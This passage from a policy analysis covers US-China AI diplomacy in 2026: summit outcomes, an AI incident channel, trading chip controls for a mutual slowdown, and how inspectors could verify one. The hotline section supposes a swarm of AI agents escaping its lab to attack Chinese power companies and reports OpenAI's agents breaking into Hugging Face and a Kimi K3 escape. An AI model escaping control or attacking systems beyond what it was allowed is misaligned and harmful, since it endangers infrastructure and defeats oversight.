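| Anthropic's training delay, November | At least six weeks | Restraint by one company |
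| Gao Wen's remarks, December | Nothing | Rejection of a general slowdown |

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest sunk cost. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead, and the company can't recover the time if its competitors use it. Part of the delay may have been in Anthropic's interest anyway, since it had security problems to fix and stolen weights would hurt its business. Outsiders also have to take its word for when training would otherwise have begun. The commitment to evaluators ties Anthropic's hands, but only while the evaluators are independent and free to speak. OpenAI's slowdown is harder to judge because Altman gave no figure for it.

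The two governments gave up almost nothing to signal restraint. The sacrifices they made in 2026 signaled that they intended to compete. Washington gave up sales and risked retaliation with its November rule on remote computing, while Beijing held back Nvidia chips that its own developers badly wanted. Each government could reasonably conclude from these sacrifices that the other was serious about the contest.

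China's rejections, like its reassurances, were easy to make and are weak evidence of what it would do. A government that would never slow down would have criticised Amodei's essay, but so would one that meant to bargain and didn't want to look eager less than two weeks before a summit. Qiushi's warning is slightly more informative because the Party could have condemned American fearmongering without telling its own officials that AI might threaten human survival. Having told them, it will find it a little harder to dismiss the danger later, though it still hasn't made any promise that others could check.

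Beijing could signal restraint by giving something up. For example, it could refuse to register a leading Chinese model because of dangerous abilities, publish a limit on computing power for training, or let foreign evaluators into a domestic laboratory. Washington could pass a law binding its own companies. Neither government had taken such a step by early December.

### Why the essay was a poor test of an American law

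The episode is not good evidence of how China would respond to a domestic American rule, because China had no American restraint to match or exploit. In September no law had slowed American developers. A company had made a proposal, the president dismissed it the next day, and the Speaker of the House ruled out a moratorium two days after that.

The proposal also came with export restrictions. Most of the Chinese criticism concerned chips, the American lead or Amodei's motives, and very little concerned slowing American training. If Beijing had objected only to the chip controls, its public reply might have looked the same. Distinguishing China's reaction to a slowdown from its reaction to chip controls would require a case in which the United States restrained its own developers without adding new restrictions on China.

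China's refusal should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it would slow its frontier training on equal terms. Suppose a China that would never slow had a 99% chance of rejecting an essay like Amodei's, and a China that would slow on equal terms had a 95% chance because the chip controls offended it. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 51%. The percentages are invented, but the change is small whenever both would almost certainly have refused.

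For the same reason, the episode offers only limited support for the hope that China would slow. The common ground Wagner describes shows that Chinese institutions write about similar dangers, but China would probably publish such documents whether or not it was willing to slow. A refusal aimed at the chip controls doesn't imply that Beijing would accept pacing without them, and Su's remark about sovereignty and Gao's about development both suggest that it might still refuse.

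The law that Amodei outlined in November would be a better test if Congress passed it, because it would bind American developers and could take effect without any new measure against China. Observers could then watch whether Chinese developers delayed their own training, whether the CAC started asking about dangerous abilities before registering a model, and whether Xi went beyond his formula on human control. The export restrictions already in force would still influence Beijing's response, unless the two governments had dealt with them separately.

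## What summits and trade talks have produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each meeting was a chance to separate the dispute over chips from the question of whether to slow AI development. By December they had started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they had announced no limit on how fast either country trains frontier models.

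### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and they created no way to verify compliance. But the commitment was specific, and both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting. Few of the results from 2026 are both specific and reported by both governments.

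### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve. On 9 September, MOFCOM referred to an AI dialogue that the presidents had already agreed on, probably meaning an understanding from this visit. Six days after leaving Beijing, Trump called off the signing of his AI order because of America's lead over China.

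Trade negotiators did the preparatory work on AI for the September summit. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) is mainly about trade and mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. MOFCOM later called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

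Trump sounded less interested. On 24 September, a few hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Later that day, standing next to Trump, Xi said their countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump's claim about China is compatible with Xi's statement only if Xi wanted human control without any new joint rules.

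Both governments published their results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces the same two things but calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this name. China's list does not mention that agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

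Both accounts also leave "incident" undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel or what each government would tell the other.

American officials quickly moved to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He may have been thinking of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

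### Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the November summit in a speech on the 10th. He said the governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned against illusions about the two governments' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

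Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails, and neither government has published a list of them.

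The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting also omits this. The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a television interview with one government's treasury secretary. Its scope is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as keeping AI from launching major strikes on its own, which would leave out most military uses, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

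Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His position allows for a few guardrails between the two governments, but leaves little room for a treaty that other countries could join. A slowdown would eventually need cooperation from some of those countries, because Chinese and American companies both use data centres abroad.

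### What is binding, funded or scheduled

| Result | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | None | Next exchange due in November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | None | No start date |
| "Minimum guardrails" | None, and no published text | None |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | None, and no published text | None |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not yet signed | "As soon as possible" |
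| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | None until each government changes its tariffs | None given in September |
| Suspended export rules under the trade truce | Yes, in each country's own regulations | Until 10 January 2027 |

The only result with legal force is about trade. Neither government has announced a budget or staff for the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" on AI probably meant the Shenzhen summit itself, and neither government seems to have publicised a separate session by early December.

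The rare earths dispute suggests caution about American accounts of what China has promised. In November 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. Six months later the White House said that China would address shortages of four of these minerals, and in September 2026 it said the two countries were still working on the problem. China had suspended its newest rules but kept its earlier licences. American officials could easily overstate a Chinese commitment on military AI if they could overstate one on mineral shipments, which companies can count.

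### AI as part of a trade negotiation

Bessent and He now handle AI alongside tariffs, rare earths and farm goods, so the AI talks largely follow the schedule of the trade talks. The truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025 was supposed to last until November 2026, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. In September the two countries extended it by only two months, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The presidents are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before the suspension of the export rules is due to end.

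Each government wants something the other controls. Washington wants rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels". Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, according to Roytburg. Washington instead tightened them with its rule on remote computing, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained after the meeting.

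Linking AI to trade lets negotiators offer something in return for a concession. China might accept a slowdown that left it in second place if it got chips or lower tariffs in exchange. Negotiators who dealt only with AI safety could offer neither, but Bessent and He Lifeng can bargain over both. They have already seen such an exchange work. In July 2025, Washington lifted its limits on chip design software in return for rare earths.

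Linkage means that a dispute over something else could stop the safety talks. Beijing has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. Linkage also encourages each government to demand concessions for steps it would otherwise take anyway. If China wants an incident channel for its own protection but knows that Washington wants one too, it can refuse to agree to one until it gets access to chips.

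The chip dispute has also spread to AI safety discussions elsewhere. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology."

The November summit is slight evidence against the fear that linking AI safety talks to disputes over chips will prevent cooperation. China protested the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures, but two days later Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing might have offered more without the rule, though nobody outside the talks can know.

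Whether tying an AI agreement to trade helps probably depends on the agreement. Both governments gain from warning each other about an AI system that has escaped, so neither needs a concession in return, and tying the warnings to tariffs only adds ways for them to fail. But China would want something in return for a limit on frontier training, and the trade talks are the obvious place to negotiate it.

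### Trading chip controls for a slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI, to get a mutual pacing deal. Chip controls are the obvious tool for this.

The threat of throttling works in the stag hunt described earlier. Once slowing together meant that China stayed second, it scored −6 by slowing with the United States and −5 by racing alone. If racing alone also brought throttling that lowered China's score by 3, it would score −8, and slowing would be the better choice. For this to work, China has to believe that Washington will throttle it if it refuses to slow and won't if it agrees.

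The second is harder to believe, because Washington set no conditions for lifting its existing controls and has often changed its chip policy. Beijing could reasonably expect that if it slowed down, it would still face new controls for some other reason. China can also answer throttling with its controls on rare earths, so carrying out the threat would hurt the United States.

Salib's proposal fits China's interests better if Washington offers to remove existing controls instead of threatening new ones. This would reduce the harm to China of being second as well as the reward for racing. But if the deal collapsed, China would still have the chips it had received for slowing down, and they would help it race.

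Rented computing would reduce that risk. Washington could let Chinese companies use a set amount of computing power in data centres outside China, under conditions that inspectors could check, and cut off access if Beijing broke the agreement. The November rule blocked much of this access, but it allows licences, so Washington could restore it without a new law. China's leaders would dislike depending on computers that the United States could switch off, and would probably treat the offer as a supplement to their own chip industry, not a replacement.

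### Limits on new data centres

The two governments could instead limit how much new data centre capacity each country builds. Large data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, so this would be one of the easier limits to check. Some American politicians want a pause on construction for domestic reasons, such as electricity prices.

China's view of a limit would depend on its form. Suppose the United States has 10 units of AI computing power and China has 2, invented figures that reflect a large American advantage. A freeze would keep the ratio at five to one, so China would almost certainly refuse. If each country could add one unit a year, the ratio would fall below two to one after eight years, with the United States at 18 and China at 10. An equal limit on total capacity would favour China even more, because the United States would have to stop building while China continued.

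Equal limits in megawatts would allow China less computing than the United States, because Chinese AI chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Limits based on chip performance would remove that disadvantage.

Even a generous limit would conflict with China's plans to spread AI through its economy, because factories, hospitals and government offices need data centres to run finished models. China would find a limit on frontier training alone easier to accept, since it could keep building capacity for everyday use. That limit would be harder to verify, though, because inspectors can see a building much more easily than they can tell whether the computers inside are training a model or running one.

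A limit on new capacity would also slow progress less than its size suggests, because companies could move existing chips from serving customers to training, and better methods would let them do more with each chip.

### An incident hotline

The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for an incident hotline would require much less of China. A hotline wouldn't change the balance of computing power, and it fits Xi's call for early warning and emergency response. The channel the two countries agreed to in September is a first step toward one.

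Its main use would be to prevent a mistake about who is responsible for an attack. If a swarm of agents from an American laboratory escaped and began to break into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials might take this for an American military operation. An early call from Washington, with technical details that helped China stop the agents, could keep the accident from turning into a confrontation. Incidents can already involve models from both countries. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company, its staff fought them with an open Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked their requests for help.

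For the channel to work, the governments would have to agree on what to report. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear weapons in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that could lead to a detonation. An AI agreement could cover any system that operates outside its developer's control and attacks computers in another country. That would include the escaped swarm described above but not the Kimi K3 escape, in which the model attacked nobody else.

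Both governments would also have reasons to stay silent. A report would reveal what a model can do and which defences failed, and China might expect Washington to use an admission as grounds for new restrictions. A promise not to punish a country for what it reports would help, though it would be hard to enforce. Even if one government did try to make contact, the other might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

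A hotline would not slow anyone down. It might prepare the way for a slowdown by giving both governments the same information about accidents.

### Amodei's verified slowdown

Amodei would support a joint slowdown by the United States and China only if each could confirm that the other was slowing down. He proposed a sequence of steps to the Security Council on 23 September, Roytburg reports. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, the easiest step because it requires no inspections.

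China has few objections to the small agreements, and a mutual condition protects it if Washington breaks its promise. But Amodei would keep the export controls, so China would be letting inspectors into its data centres to preserve a gap it wants to close. Salib's approach has an advantage here because it treats the controls as something to trade.

A narrower agreement might suit China better. Gao Wen, who opposes a general slowdown, would restrict systems that can change their own objectives. Both governments could agree to keep humans in charge of each new generation of models and leave other frontier work unrestricted. This would restrict China less than a limit on all training, but it would be about the hardest kind of limit to verify.

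### What inspectors would have to see

A full pacing agreement would require each government to know how many advanced chips the other has, how much power they use and what they are running.

| What to verify | What outsiders can check now | What an agreement could add | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade data, company accounts, estimates of factory output | Registers of serial numbers and spot checks | Smuggled chips, undeclared domestic production |
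| Power use | Satellite images of large sites | Meters at declared sites | Small sites, and what the power is for |
| Training runs | Models after their release | Records that inspectors can test | Runs on undeclared chips |
| New methods and self-improvement | Published research | Evaluators inside companies | Probably most of it |

Chips are the best place for inspectors to start because few factories can make advanced ones, but public information about them is poor. The estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong doesn't match Nvidia's accounts, even though these are legal, licensed chips from a listed company. Inspectors would have more trouble tracking the output of Chinese factories, since nobody outside China sees their records.

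A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. But the CAC summoned Nvidia in 2025 over this kind of feature, and China would be unlikely to accept it in American chips unless Chinese engineers could examine the design and the United States accepted the same checks.

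Power use can reveal large training runs but not small ones. Running at 40% of their top speed, about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, in 90 days. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip for servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can easily spot a site of that size, but many data centres that large only serve customers. A patient developer could instead use 8,000 chips for a year, drawing about 11 megawatts, or divide the work among several sites. As training methods improve, developers will also need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

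Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre to find out what declared chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat short parts of the run to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could check a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. The method does not cover chips that the developer never declared, which is why the registers matter.

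Recent training methods make this work harder. Training once looked different from ordinary use because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly. Much training now consists of a model repeatedly attempting tasks and learning from the successful attempts, and most of that computing looks like serving customers. The computing used by AI agents that carry out research for their developer looks even more like serving customers. To detect recursive self-improvement, an inspector would have to know what the company had asked its models to do, which probably means having people inside the company.

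No two rival states have tried anything like this for AI. Without further agreement, outsiders can watch releases, construction and trade, and each government can add what its spies learn. That might expose a very large violation, but it couldn't confirm that a company was training its next model more slowly.

Imperfect verification is enough if it catches cheating before the cheater gains much. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and both countries agree to work at half pace. If China secretly kept to full pace for six months, the lead would shrink to five months. If the United States did the same, the lead would grow to eleven. The Americans could discover China's cheating late and still be ahead, while China would discover American cheating only after falling further behind, so in one sense China needs inspections more.

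Without inspections, China would also find it easier than the United States to learn whether the other side was complying. American employees, journalists, investors and members of Congress would have a fair chance of exposing a large secret training run, and Washington has no comparable sources in China. American negotiators would therefore probably ask for more access than China felt it needed in return, and the Ministry of State Security would have to agree to let foreigners into China's most valuable laboratories.
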